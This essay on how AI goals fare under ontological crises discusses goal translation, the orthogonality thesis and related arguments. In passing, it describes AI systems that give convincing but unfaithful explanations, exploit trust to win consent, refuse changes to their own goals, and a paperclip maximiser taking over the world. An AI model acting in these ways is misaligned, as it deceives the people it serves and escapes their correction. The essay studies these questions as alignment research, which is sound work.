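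Pärnpuu's hardest case is incommensurability, which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend described in 1962. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motion of the planets well, but Feyerabend held that their concepts have no logical relation to each other. If so, no bridge law can connect them, and more observations will not help. An agent would have to understand both theories and might have to give up the old concept. This mainly threatens goals stated in terms from physics, such as increasing a ball's mass. Feyerabend probably overstated the gap, since Einstein's equations give almost the same results as Newton's at everyday speeds. An agent could use this to work out roughly what its old word covered.

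A discovery can also leave a category unchanged but show the agent that the world is larger than it thought. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work because this helps the economy. When it learns astrophysics, its contribution seems negligible compared with the whole universe. Similarly, an agent that aims to raise the share of all water that is clean would see that share fall sharply if it learned that Jupiter's moon Europa probably has more water than Earth's oceans. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent should go back to the intent behind its goal. The driver should ignore the rest of the universe, but a language program that knows only letters should take account of punctuation once it learns about it.

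### A hundred kilograms of jade

When a kind splits, the effect on a goal depends on how the goal defines the kind. Suppose a collector tells an agent to hoard as much jade as possible, and the agent measures its success in kilograms. After storing 100 kg, it learns mineralogy, and tests show that 60 kg is nephrite and 40 kg is jadeite. A dealer then offers 45 kg of jadeite for 30 kg of nephrite.

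| What "jade" covers | Jade before the trade | Jade after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Nephrite only | 60 kg | 30 kg |
| Either mineral | 100 kg | 115 kg |
| The one mineral that all the stones share | 0 kg | 0 kg |

The trade halves the stock on one reading and increases it by 15 kg on another. The last reading applies if the designer assumed that jade was a single mineral. The stones have no mineral in common, so the agent has nothing to collect, just as it would if its goal were to store phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

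The agent might give each reading a weight and maximise the weighted average. If the weight on nephrite alone is *w* and the rest is on "either mineral", the stock is worth 60*w* + 100(1 − *w*) before the trade and 30*w* + 115(1 − *w*) after it. The trade raises the average whenever *w* is less than one third.

*Ontology identification* advises against this kind of averaging and recommends that the agent ask its programmers, especially if the readings favour different actions. This is good advice for jade. If LaPorte is right that nothing had settled what the word covered, then *w* does not estimate any fact, and the agent could choose whatever value made its preferred trade look good.

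Isotopes raise the same question about water, but the answer matters far less. Even if we didn't count molecules containing deuterium as water, the total in a 100,000-litre reservoir would fall by only about 30 litres. The question hardly arises for paperclips, since a box with 60 steel clips and 40 plastic ones contains 100 paperclips.

### Witches and plague masks

Pärnpuu calls goals that rest on a false belief "warrantless goals". In one example, somebody in the Middle Ages builds a machine to fight disease by killing witches. After it has killed as many as it can, people are still falling ill. If the machine measures its success by the level of disease, it still has something to pursue, although Pärnpuu finds it hard to see how it would shift its target from witches to bacteria and viruses.

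Defining such a goal by samples could make it worse. Suppose the builders had pointed to some of the accused and told the machine to find more people of the same kind. The goal might then still cover real people after the machine stopped believing in witchcraft, when we would want it to drop the goal. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" similarly referred to oxygen although phlogiston does not exist.

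A comparable discovery about paperclips is hard to imagine, because the people who make them are unlikely to all be wrong about whether they hold paper. Plague masks come closest, since they never protected anyone from the plague. An agent whose goal was to supply masks that protect against plague would learn that none of its masks did. But it could design one that worked, whereas an agent can't make phlogiston.

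### Changes in people

Some categories depend on how people speak and behave, and Pärnpuu treats changes in these categories as a separate problem of social context. One example is an agent that looks after people's health and defines human beings in purely biological terms. As people acquire artificial limbs and computer implants, the definition fits them less well, and a patient with many implants might come to harm in surgery. Another example is the category "person", which in some societies did not include slaves. If slaveholders had built a machine to serve "persons" and it still used their definition, people today would consider the result a disaster.

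Pärnpuu also points out that an agent would learn about such categories by watching people. An observer could have learned a good deal about whom the early United States counted as a person by seeing who was allowed to vote, but nobody can learn about undiscovered physics by watching people who have not discovered it. The paperclip agent therefore has to keep watching people to know what they count as a paperclip, while the water agent only needs its samples.

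If people died out, the water agent could carry on as before, but a paperclip agent whose goal required users could not. Such a goal also raises the question of who counts as a user. *Ontology identification* compares asking whether a chimpanzee is a person to asking whether carbon-14 is carbon. Both questions arise when something that seemed to be a single unit turns out to have parts, some of which other things share. An agent that came to think of people as collections of abilities might have to decide whether a robot that clips sheets together is a user.

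This also limits the advice to ask the programmers. The agent has to find them in its new model, which may be hard if its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields.

### Translating a utility function

If people are unavailable or too slow to ask, the agent needs its own rule for carrying a goal from one model to another. De Blanc proposed one. The agent keeps its old utility function *U* and looks for a map φ (phi) from the states of its new ontology O₁ back to the states of its old ontology O₀. It scores a new state by translating it and looking up the old score:

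*U*: O₀ → ℝ  φ: O₁ → O₀  new utility function = *U* ∘ φ

The map can match a new state to several old states by giving each old state a probability. The new state's score is then the average of the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that both models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At every step the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives one of a fixed set of sensor readings. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

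The agent also looks for a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get almost the same answer as the new model gives directly. The agent therefore chooses the maps that minimise this sum, over all actions *x*:

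Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the terms with A, which would give matrices of the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

He tested the method on an agent that can step left or right in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while every other place scores 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

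A simple search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the second place to the old second place, and the fourth to the old third. The middle place had no counterpart, and φ mapped it to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The new scores are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

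A small change to the goal gives a less tidy result. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the five places scores of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle place would count as about half of what the agent wanted. Even the original goal is ambiguous, because "the right end" and "the fourth place from the left" were the same place in the old corridor. If the designers had wanted the agent to press a switch at the fourth place, the translation would send it one step too far.

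### Hidden nature or behaviour?

De Blanc's formula contains only actions, changes of state and sensor readings. He also requires that the labels on the states make no difference, so calling a state "tank full of water" has no effect. Suppose the old model has one state for a full tank and one for an empty tank, and the new model distinguishes a tank of H2O from a tank of Putnam's XYZ. If the two liquids look alike and respond alike to everything the agent can do, φ will map both to "full", and XYZ will score as highly as water. If some action separates them, φ will favour whichever liquid behaves more as the old model predicted, whether or not it is the liquid in the river.

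The method therefore tracks how things behave and ignores their hidden nature. It would probably treat nephrite and jadeite alike if the agent could only look at stones and lift them. Chemists and mineralogists often discover hidden differences with new instruments, but de Blanc assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves new sensors and motors for later work.

Paperclips suit the method better, because most of what matters about a clip is what it does. Multiple realizability causes little trouble because φ runs from the new model to the old one. The agent only has to map each arrangement of atoms it meets to the right old state, not list every arrangement that could be a clip. A clip too small to hold paper would not behave like the clips in the old model, so there would be no reason for φ to map it to one. But an agent that judges clips by behaviour can't consider who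 made them or why, unless the states of its old model included those facts.

The method would also, surprisingly, turn the goal of storing phlogiston into the goal of storing firewood. In the old model, wood full of phlogiston burns when lit, and in the new model unburnt wood does the same, so φ would match the two. This may even be what the agent's designers needed. But φ has to map every state in the new model to the old one, so the method can never show that the goal was a mistake.

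### Concepts that any model must contain

De Blanc's search returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a good translation must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each model contains latent variables that account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever variables he uses.

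Alice can be sure of this if and only if each part of the world is enough by itself to determine her variable. The condition is sufficient because her variable is then something the two parts have in common, and Bob's variables have to account for everything the parts have in common. It is necessary because Bob could use a complete description of either part as his variable, which would account for everything that part shares with the other. For his variable to determine Alice's in both cases, each part alone must be enough to determine hers.

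Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable portion of a gas in a closed container gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant portions provide almost no further information about each other. This helps with the household heating system that lost its definition of warmth when its designers gave it quantum physics. If its old and new models agree about two separate portions of the air in the living room, and the new model explains what the portions have in common, then the new model must contain temperature in some form, though the system would still have to find it.

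The theorem also holds approximately. In a worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Unless the coin is almost fair, the two batches usually agree. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with one bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

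Water roughly meets the condition, since a bucket from any stretch of the river is enough to show that the liquid is H2O. Jade doesn't meet it if one crate holds nephrite and the other jadeite, though both crates contain a tough stone that takes a polish. Whether paperclips meet it depends on which two parts of the world the agents consider. Two boxes of clips both reveal the clips' shape and stiffness, but not their use. Two busy offices both reveal that people use clips to hold paper together. An agent whose new model left out people and offices could therefore still find a paperclip's shape, but would have no guarantee of finding its purpose again.

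### Agents that never change their ontology

De Blanc describes an agent that replaces one ontology with another, but some agents could never do this. If the designers write an agent's goal and its prior (its starting probabilities for different hypotheses) in the same ontology, new evidence can make the agent more confused or lead it to an odd explanation in the old terms, like the diamond maximizer's giant computer. But its utility function applies to every hypothesis it can consider, so strictly speaking it never has an ontological crisis.

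This is a fair objection to how de Blanc sets up the problem, but it doesn't make the agent safer. *ontology identification* points out that an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but is indifferent between all universes that contain them. In effect, the diamond maximizer cares only about diamond made of carbon atoms that have no parts, and our universe has no such diamond.

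An agent with a fixed ontology of clips, sheets of paper and people would go wrong less often, because that ontology doesn't specify what everything is ultimately made of. But the agent would be bad at tasks such as metallurgy, which require a more detailed model of matter. Designers might let it build any models it likes and score outcomes only in the original terms, but it would then need a map like φ from each new model to those terms, so the translation problem would return.

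### Exact specifications

Another idea, which Petersen considers in a caveat at the end of his paper, is to write the goal so precisely that nothing remains to interpret. Designers might describe a paperclip as an object "composed of this alloy to this tolerance, in this shape to this tolerance", within a certain range of sizes. The description mentions neither paper nor people, so the machine would not have to determine whether clips that nobody can use still count.

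Petersen is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal. He suggests that a goal's content may depend partly on the means available for achieving it, and a superintelligence would have a huge range of means. But he allows that he may be wrong, and says that if he is, "we would still be in serious trouble", because his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to become ethical apply only to goals it has to learn.

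Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks that Petersen does not need the caveat, because even technical terms can change their meaning. People define each technical term using others, and the whole network rests on scientific theories. His example is the metre, which since 1983 has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Anyone who uses it therefore relies on "light", "vacuum" and "second". If the theories behind these words turned out to be wrong or confused, an agent would have to reinterpret a goal stated in metres, or abandon it as meaningless.

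He compares this to receiving an old instruction about aether, phlogiston or "vital force". We could read it as the people who wrote it understood it and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or read it as they would have understood it if they had known what we know, and have to guess what they would have wanted. Either way, the result would differ from what they had in mind. He notes that lawyers have a similar long-running dispute about how to read constitutions.

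Totschnig is right that no specification is independent of theory, but his own example suggests that this matters less than he thinks. The 1983 definition of the metre replaced one based on light from krypton atoms, and scientists chose its number so that the metre stayed the same length, as nearly as anyone could measure. A three-centimetre clip therefore remained three centimetres long. A more radical theory might do more damage, but it would still have to explain why rulers agree with one another. Words such as "phlogiston" failed because they depended on one mistaken explanation, whereas people can measure length in many independent ways.

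A more detailed definition can also settle some questions in advance. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a site about AI safety, defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons", so carbon-14 already counts. But the definition now depends on protons, neutrons and the strong force that binds them, and it leaves other questions open, such as exactly when a quantum system counts as bound.

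Petersen's alloy and tolerances would make the paperclip goal much more like a natural-kind goal. It would no longer depend on what people do, so it would survive their disappearance. But the machine could then go on making clips when nobody was left to use them. A designer who wants the goal to depend on people's needs has to accept that it can change when people change.

### Systems that change what words mean

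An agent can also cause the changes in practice that upset its goal. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fit poorly with the world that a widely used AI system helps to create. For instance, "helpfulness" takes on a different meaning once millions of people write with AI and the world is full of AI-generated misinformation. Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distributional shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those it trained on. More training data can correct an ordinary shift, but it doesn't help here, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

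Two of Spizzirri's examples concern words that turn out to have two possible meanings. Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later, the system can give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the training did not distinguish them. In the other example, an assistant may learn to get people's consent before it acts, and then build up so much trust that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval is explicit, but they may not have chosen freely.

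These cases resemble jade, since one word covers two things that had always occurred together in the samples. But Spizzirri makes the stronger claim that the distinctions did not exist when developers trained the system. This is doubtful, because people have always been able to give convincing explanations that were not their real reasons, and courts were setting aside agreements obtained through undue influence long before computers existed. The training examples seem instead to have been too crude to capture distinctions that people already made.

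Spizzirri accepts that continually updating a system is the right direction, but objects that each update only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target until the next one. Spizzirri proposes instead that a system's values should develop through continuous interaction with people, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. A further problem is that the system can then influence its own goal by helping to form the practice that determines it, like an agent that persuades an office to call bent wire offcuts "paperclips".

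The argument is more convincing for artifacts whose role depends on a convention. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep the original of every contract. As long as people sign contracts on paper, the original is the sheet they signed. The agent then introduces electronic signatures to save time, and every contract becomes a file with identical copies on several computers. Studying the files won't show which copy is the original, so the agent has to find out why the company wanted originals.

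## Does the instability of goals count against the orthogonality thesis?

An agent that has to find out why its company wanted original contracts is revising its idea of its own goal as it learns. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a very intelligent agent would do so much of this that it could not keep a goal like making paperclips. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis, which allows almost any final goal at almost any level of intelligence, is false or at least misleading. Their argument has three steps:

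1. What a goal covers depends on the agent's model of the world.
2. A learning agent keeps changing its model, so what its goal covers will shift.
3. The shifts favour certain targets, such as natural kinds or aims that most intelligent agents would share.

Together these steps imply that highly intelligent agents will tend to end up with similar goals, whatever they start with. Few critics of the thesis defend every step, and those who accept the last one disagree about which goals the shifts lead to.

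The thesis also comes in several versions. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that if aliens paid a million dollars for every new paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The weak form of the thesis holds that some possible agent does the same reasoning without the payment, because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, since the only hard part is making the paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong post, separates logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, from empirical orthogonality, the claim that realistic training and competition could plausibly produce one. It accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

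### The finality argument

Many writers on AI risk think that a rational agent would never change its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. The agent judges every action by its final goal, including changing that goal, and by that standard the change is a mistake. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants to make paperclips would keep that goal because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and no goal ranks above the final one. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die.

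The argument gives its supporters reason for both fear and hope, because it implies that an AI would pursue its goal forever, whether that goal is absurd or is to serve humanity.

Totschnig first considers two objections that he finds inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their purpose in life, for example by giving up a political cause to look after a family. Defenders reply that such people never had a single final goal, because evolution left them with a muddle of instincts and social influences. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence, while turning the universe into office supplies seems mad. Defenders reply that this projects human good sense onto machines. Totschnig grants that both replies have some merit.

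He then objects that the finality argument wrongly treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. The separation looks natural in today's machines because programmers could tell a self-driving car to knock over stop signs, and its knowledge of roads would be as useful as before. But such a car learns only about road traffic. An AI with a general understanding of the world would keep learning, and Totschnig thinks this could change the goal's meaning and its validity (whether the AI considers the goal worth pursuing).

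### The same goal, better understood?

Totschnig's case about meaning rests on examples such as Petersen's unusable paperclips and old instructions about phlogiston. Defenders of the thesis can answer that the goal is still nominally "maximise the number of paperclips". Totschnig replies that this gives the designers no control, because nobody can predict how an AI will interpret the words. Humans have held many different worldviews, and an AI's may be stranger than any of them. In his view, an AI that reinterprets its goal is in practice deciding for itself what the goal is.

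This is a good reason for designers to worry, but it doesn't show that every goal changes when an agent learns. *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* defends that stronger claim. It argues from semiotics, the study of signs, that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs, so any useful new knowledge changes the meaning of the goal. Its example is a program that learns to fetch yellow cheese in video-game mazes. If the cheese in a new maze is white, such a program often heads for yellow objects instead. A superintelligent version might realise that the maze is only software and plan to create a virtual maze with yellow cheese. Cheese would then come to mean a digital object that the program can make.

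A reader replied that the smarter agent has a richer conception of its goal, but not necessarily a different goal. This seems right, since the agent that filled a reservoir learned chemistry without any change in what counted as water. Goals about jade and other vague kinds do become ambiguous, however, so learning changes what some goals cover but not others.

Totschnig considers his argument about validity the stronger of the two and calls it incontrovertible. He holds that a goal has authority only because it serves some higher value. A general AI would understand this, so it would not pursue just any goal that people gave it. It would ask where values come from. The four main philosophical answers are the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will, and Totschnig argues that the AI would probably change its original goal whichever one it accepted.

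The weak point in Totschnig's argument is the step from understanding to motivation. An AI could know that people expect goals to have a justification and still not look for one. Arbital describes a paperclip maximiser as a system that only ever answers factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. When it rewrites its own code, it compares how many paperclips different versions would make. It never considers whether making paperclips is justified, so learning that it isn't would not change what it does. Totschnig may be right about agents that care whether their goals are valid, but he gives no reason why every intelligent agent must care.

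### Does an agent have to guard its goal?

Even if learning does not force an agent to change its goal, the agent might give it up. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that this would not be irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. So she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

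A critic replied that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and can see that she must keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when she fails.

The disagreement is largely about how the agent scores the future. Write *s*ₜ for the state of the world on day *t*, V₀ for the goal the agent has now and Vₜ for the goal it will have on day *t*. An agent could maximise either of two sums:

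Σₜ V₀(*s*ₜ)  or  Σₜ Vₜ(*s*ₜ)

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips today. Tomorrow it will make 10 more, unless it presses a button tonight that makes it want cakes instead, in which case it will bake 10 cakes. An agent that judges both days by its present goal scores 20 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it presses it, so it has a reason not to press it. An agent that judges each day by that day's goal scores 20 either way, so it has no reason to prefer either option. But this second agent would also willingly press a button that gave it a goal that everything satisfied. Designers would have little use for such an agent, so they will probably try to build agents more like the first. Southan and colleagues accept that there may be reasons of this kind to expect AI systems to keep their goals, and deny only that instrumental rationality is one of them.

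However, scoring by the present goal doesn't protect an agent from an ontological crisis. To choose between two translations of its goal, the agent would need to know which leads to better results by the old goal. But, as in de Blanc's set-up, the old goal gives no scores to states of the new model, so the agent can't use it to rank the translations. At most, the agent can choose a general method of translation in advance, perhaps one that gave sensible answers when its model changed before.

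In the 2016 essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis suggests that people survive such crises because they have no fixed goal to protect. A person considers a shocking discovery in many different moods and states of mind, copes better in some than in others, and gradually becomes someone with somewhat different values. Gillis reasons that if this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A machine that rigidly kept pursuing paperclips would be unable to do the science it needed to take over the world, and people could find and destroy it in time.

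The essay gives little evidence that this is the only way. An agent could instead keep its old categories alongside its new theories. Gillis also admits that the argument is little comfort, since a dangerous AI would only have to drift towards some other alien goal before it destroyed us.

### Beliefs and values that don't come apart

The 2026 post draws on the obliqueness thesis, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2024. The name comes from a diagram with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. If the two are orthogonal, an agent can become more intelligent without any tendency to change its goals. If they are diagonal, all agents' goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both claims and argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, because agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that learning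 improves and values that it does not affect.

One of Taylor's arguments is that intelligence and goals are correlated, because people usually state goals in terms of some ontology and more intelligent agents have more accurate ontologies. Paperclips, for example, seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and fit less naturally into the thinking of much more intelligent ones. When an agent's ontology changes, its goals have to be translated from the old model to the new one. Taylor compares this to matching a person's old mental map of a house with a corrected map that has more rooms, connected in different ways. The two maps cannot be lined up without distorting one of them. An agent could choose the translation with the least distortion, as de Blanc's method does, but Taylor suspects that the measure of distortion is itself a preference, which rationality does not settle.

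A second argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to strengthen its warehouse, which would save 90 paperclips if there is a storm and waste 40 if there isn't. The agent thinks a storm has a probability of one third, so it expects to save 30 paperclips and waste about 27, and it does the work. A second agent thinks a storm has a probability of one half, but cares half as much about paperclips in a world with a storm. Its expected gain is ½ × 45 = 22.5 and its expected loss is ½ × 40 = 20, so it does the work too. The two agents would agree on every such choice, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which one had the unusual beliefs and which the unusual values.

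Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others. It shows that behaviour does not reveal where beliefs end and values begin, but a designer could still store the two separately inside a machine. The argument from ontological change is better, because even a separately stored goal has to apply to whatever the machine's model contains. But it shows only that goals change, not what they change into. Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but adds that it is unclear what the number measures.

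### Reference magnets

The last step of the argument works only if something pulls goals in a common direction. An idea that the philosopher David Lewis proposed for a different problem might supply the pull. Suppose that every word gets its reference only from the sentences people accept. Someone could then reassign all the words to different things while keeping those sentences true, and nothing would make one assignment the right one. Putnam used a puzzle like this against realism. Lewis replied that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others because they are more natural, meaning roughly that they are easier to define in terms of fundamental physics. On his view, when two candidates fit what people say equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

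Reference magnetism could explain why "gold" refers to an element and not to both gold and fool's gold. It might also apply to an AI's goals. Suppose everything in a machine's training fits two interpretations of its goal, one about things for holding paper together and the other about pieces of steel wire of a certain shape. Magnetism would favour the second because it is easier to define in physical terms. A goal about an artifact could then become a goal about something more like a natural kind. That goal would still apply when nobody was left to use the wire.

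Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, accepts that naturalness can help determine what a word refers to but doubts that it does so on its own. It seems to constrain the reference of "mass" more than that of "weight", and that of "Canberra" hardly at all. People's expectations that these words name something natural follow the same order. When people learn about fool's gold, they judge for themselves that it isn't gold. If naturalness could overrule such judgments, he points out, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about its borders. He finds it more plausible that naturalness matters because speakers' own theory of a word includes the assumption that it names something natural.

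If Chalmers is right, magnetism affects only goals that already aim at a natural kind, such as the goal of obtaining whatever is the same liquid as the samples. If a machine's idea of a paperclip includes holding paper, magnetism would not shift its goal towards bent wire. But even Lewis's version does not support convergence on a single goal, because it selects the most natural reading of each goal and there are many natural kinds. One machine might fill the universe with gold and another with carbon, and neither would be better for us than one that filled it with paperclips.

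Evidence that different minds form the same concepts can similarly be mistaken for evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Artificial neural networks seem to represent many concepts that people recognise, and researchers have had some success in merging parts of separate networks, which suggests that the networks represent the world in similar ways. This is fairly good evidence that concepts converge, at least among minds in the same environment. But minds with the same concepts can have different goals, just as people who share the concept of temperature can disagree about whether to open a window. If anything, shared concepts support the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can keep a goal about a concept if its new model of the world is sure to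 contain that concept.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favors some goals over others. A machine that wants paperclips has to learn enough science to outdo its rivals, but it also has to keep the idea of a paperclip coherent through every change in its ontology, keep caring about paperclips after it learns that this goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake don't have to spend resources on this, because every improvement in their abilities already counts as success. The post therefore predicts that the winners will want to become more intelligent, but not that they will be kind.

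The post also uses human history as evidence. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet they invented birth control and built monasteries. An urge to see what is in the next valley eventually led them to map the cosmic microwave background. If intelligence changed human motives this much, the post argues, we should doubt that a far more intelligent machine would go on wanting something as simple as paperclips.

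*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values, whereas evolved organisms learn what they need to know to survive and flourish. This is a fair description of animals, but it is weaker evidence about what a machine must be like if people train it on whatever task they choose.

Arbital had already replied to arguments from competition. A paperclip maximiser can see that science leads to more paperclips, so it will do science "for now", as energetically as a machine that loves science. The 2026 post answers that this doesn't show whether the machine's motives will survive long reflection and unforeseen changes. But the post relies on the machine being at a disadvantage because it has to translate its goal, and that disadvantage may be very small. A paperclip maximiser racing other machines can gather energy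 and knowledge first, and wait until it has won to decide whether a 20-nanometre clip counts. During the race it would behave much like any other ambitious machine, so selection would have little to act on.

The post acknowledges that a machine with a silly goal might only need to win once. It replies that a winner without rivals would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. This shows that the winner must remain intelligent, but a paperclip maximiser would want that anyway, in order to make paperclips. A reader questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful, and where software can copy itself using almost no resources, many simple, fast-changing programs might do better than a few brilliant ones.

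Unlike arguments about possible minds, this one yields testable predictions. The post's author would concede some of the argument if increasingly capable models kept their exact training targets through major changes in ontology, or if, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

### Petersen's route to ethics

Petersen reaches a much more welcome conclusion. He begins with a puzzle about how a machine could learn its final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to some other standard, which then looks like the real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. He answers that an agent can start with a vague goal and make it more specific by seeking coherence among all its goals and beliefs, as people do when they try to work out what would make them happy. Coherence is a strong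 enough standard to guide the machine, but too formal to be a goal itself.

He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street developed the example into Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

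Software can copy itself, split and merge, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same machine. Petersen says that what matters is the "teleological thread" (Bostrom's phrase), a series of agents joined by a continuing goal. The thread also runs back to the people who designed the machine, so a coherent machine would ask why they wanted paperclips and would make useful ones. Even if the designer was a mad scientist, her goals are connected to other people's, with no sharp line between them. The machine would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

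The step backwards to the designers is the least convincing. Someone can know exactly what their parents hoped for and why, and choose another life without being incoherent. A machine might likewise understand that its makers wanted to clip paper, and go on making unusable clips without being incoherent. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Making everybody's goals coherent also requires deciding how much weight each goal gets when they conflict. Petersen does not claim to have settled the matter, and puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

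### Possible agents and probable ones

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept much of this. Arbital presents the thesis as a claim that at least one possible agent combines great intelligence with a given goal. It allows that some agents may change goals as they become more intelligent and that some designs can pursue only certain goals. To refute the weak form, a critic would have to show that no possible design could keep a goal like making paperclips, and none of these arguments shows that.

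The orthogonality thesis should apply only to goals that still make sense in an accurate model of the world. A superintelligence with such a model can't increase the amount of phlogiston, just as it can't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any final goal" allows for this restriction, and the goal of making paperclips still makes sense in an accurate model.

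The strong form is more vulnerable to this objection. It is false if a paperclip maximiser has to do extra work to translate its goal, and that work is difficult in a way that making paperclips is not. Arbital concedes that special difficulties in keeping a goal would count against the thesis if they affected every goal except being nice to all sapient life. But the goal of being nice would also be difficult to translate, since "happiness" and "person" may be harder to find in a new ontology than "paperclip".

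For this reason, unstable goals are poor evidence that intelligent machines would be safe. Instability by itself only makes the outcome harder to predict. Two copies of the agent that hoarded jade, for instance, might make opposite choices after learning about jadeite and nephrite. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. For example, if only goals about an agent's own sensory inputs can survive reflection, nobody could build a machine that lastingly cared about people.

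The case for worrying about AI does not need the strong form of the thesis either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on a modest reading, on which making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is easier to believe if goals shift with learning, because designers who gave a machine the right goal could not be sure that it would keep it. Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of a superhuman AI under our control. His argument supports the second conclusion better than the first, since a machine could give up paperclips for something equally harmful.

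### How a crisis could end

An agent whose goal no longer fits its model could end up in at least four ways. The effects on the thesis and on the danger are quite different:

| Outcome | What a paperclip maximiser might do | Effect on the orthogonality thesis | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | Find the same clips in its new model and carry on | Supports it | As great as Bostrom feared, though a good goal would survive too |
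| Arbitrary choice | Decide that tiny clips count, because nothing rules them out | Little, since the new goal could be almost anything | As great, and harder to predict |
| Abandonment | Conclude that nothing counts as a paperclip and stop | Limits it to goals that make sense in an accurate model | Low, unless the machine has other goals |
| Replacement | Come to value its own intelligence, or ethics | Counts against it only if most agents would change in the same direction | Depends on the new goal |

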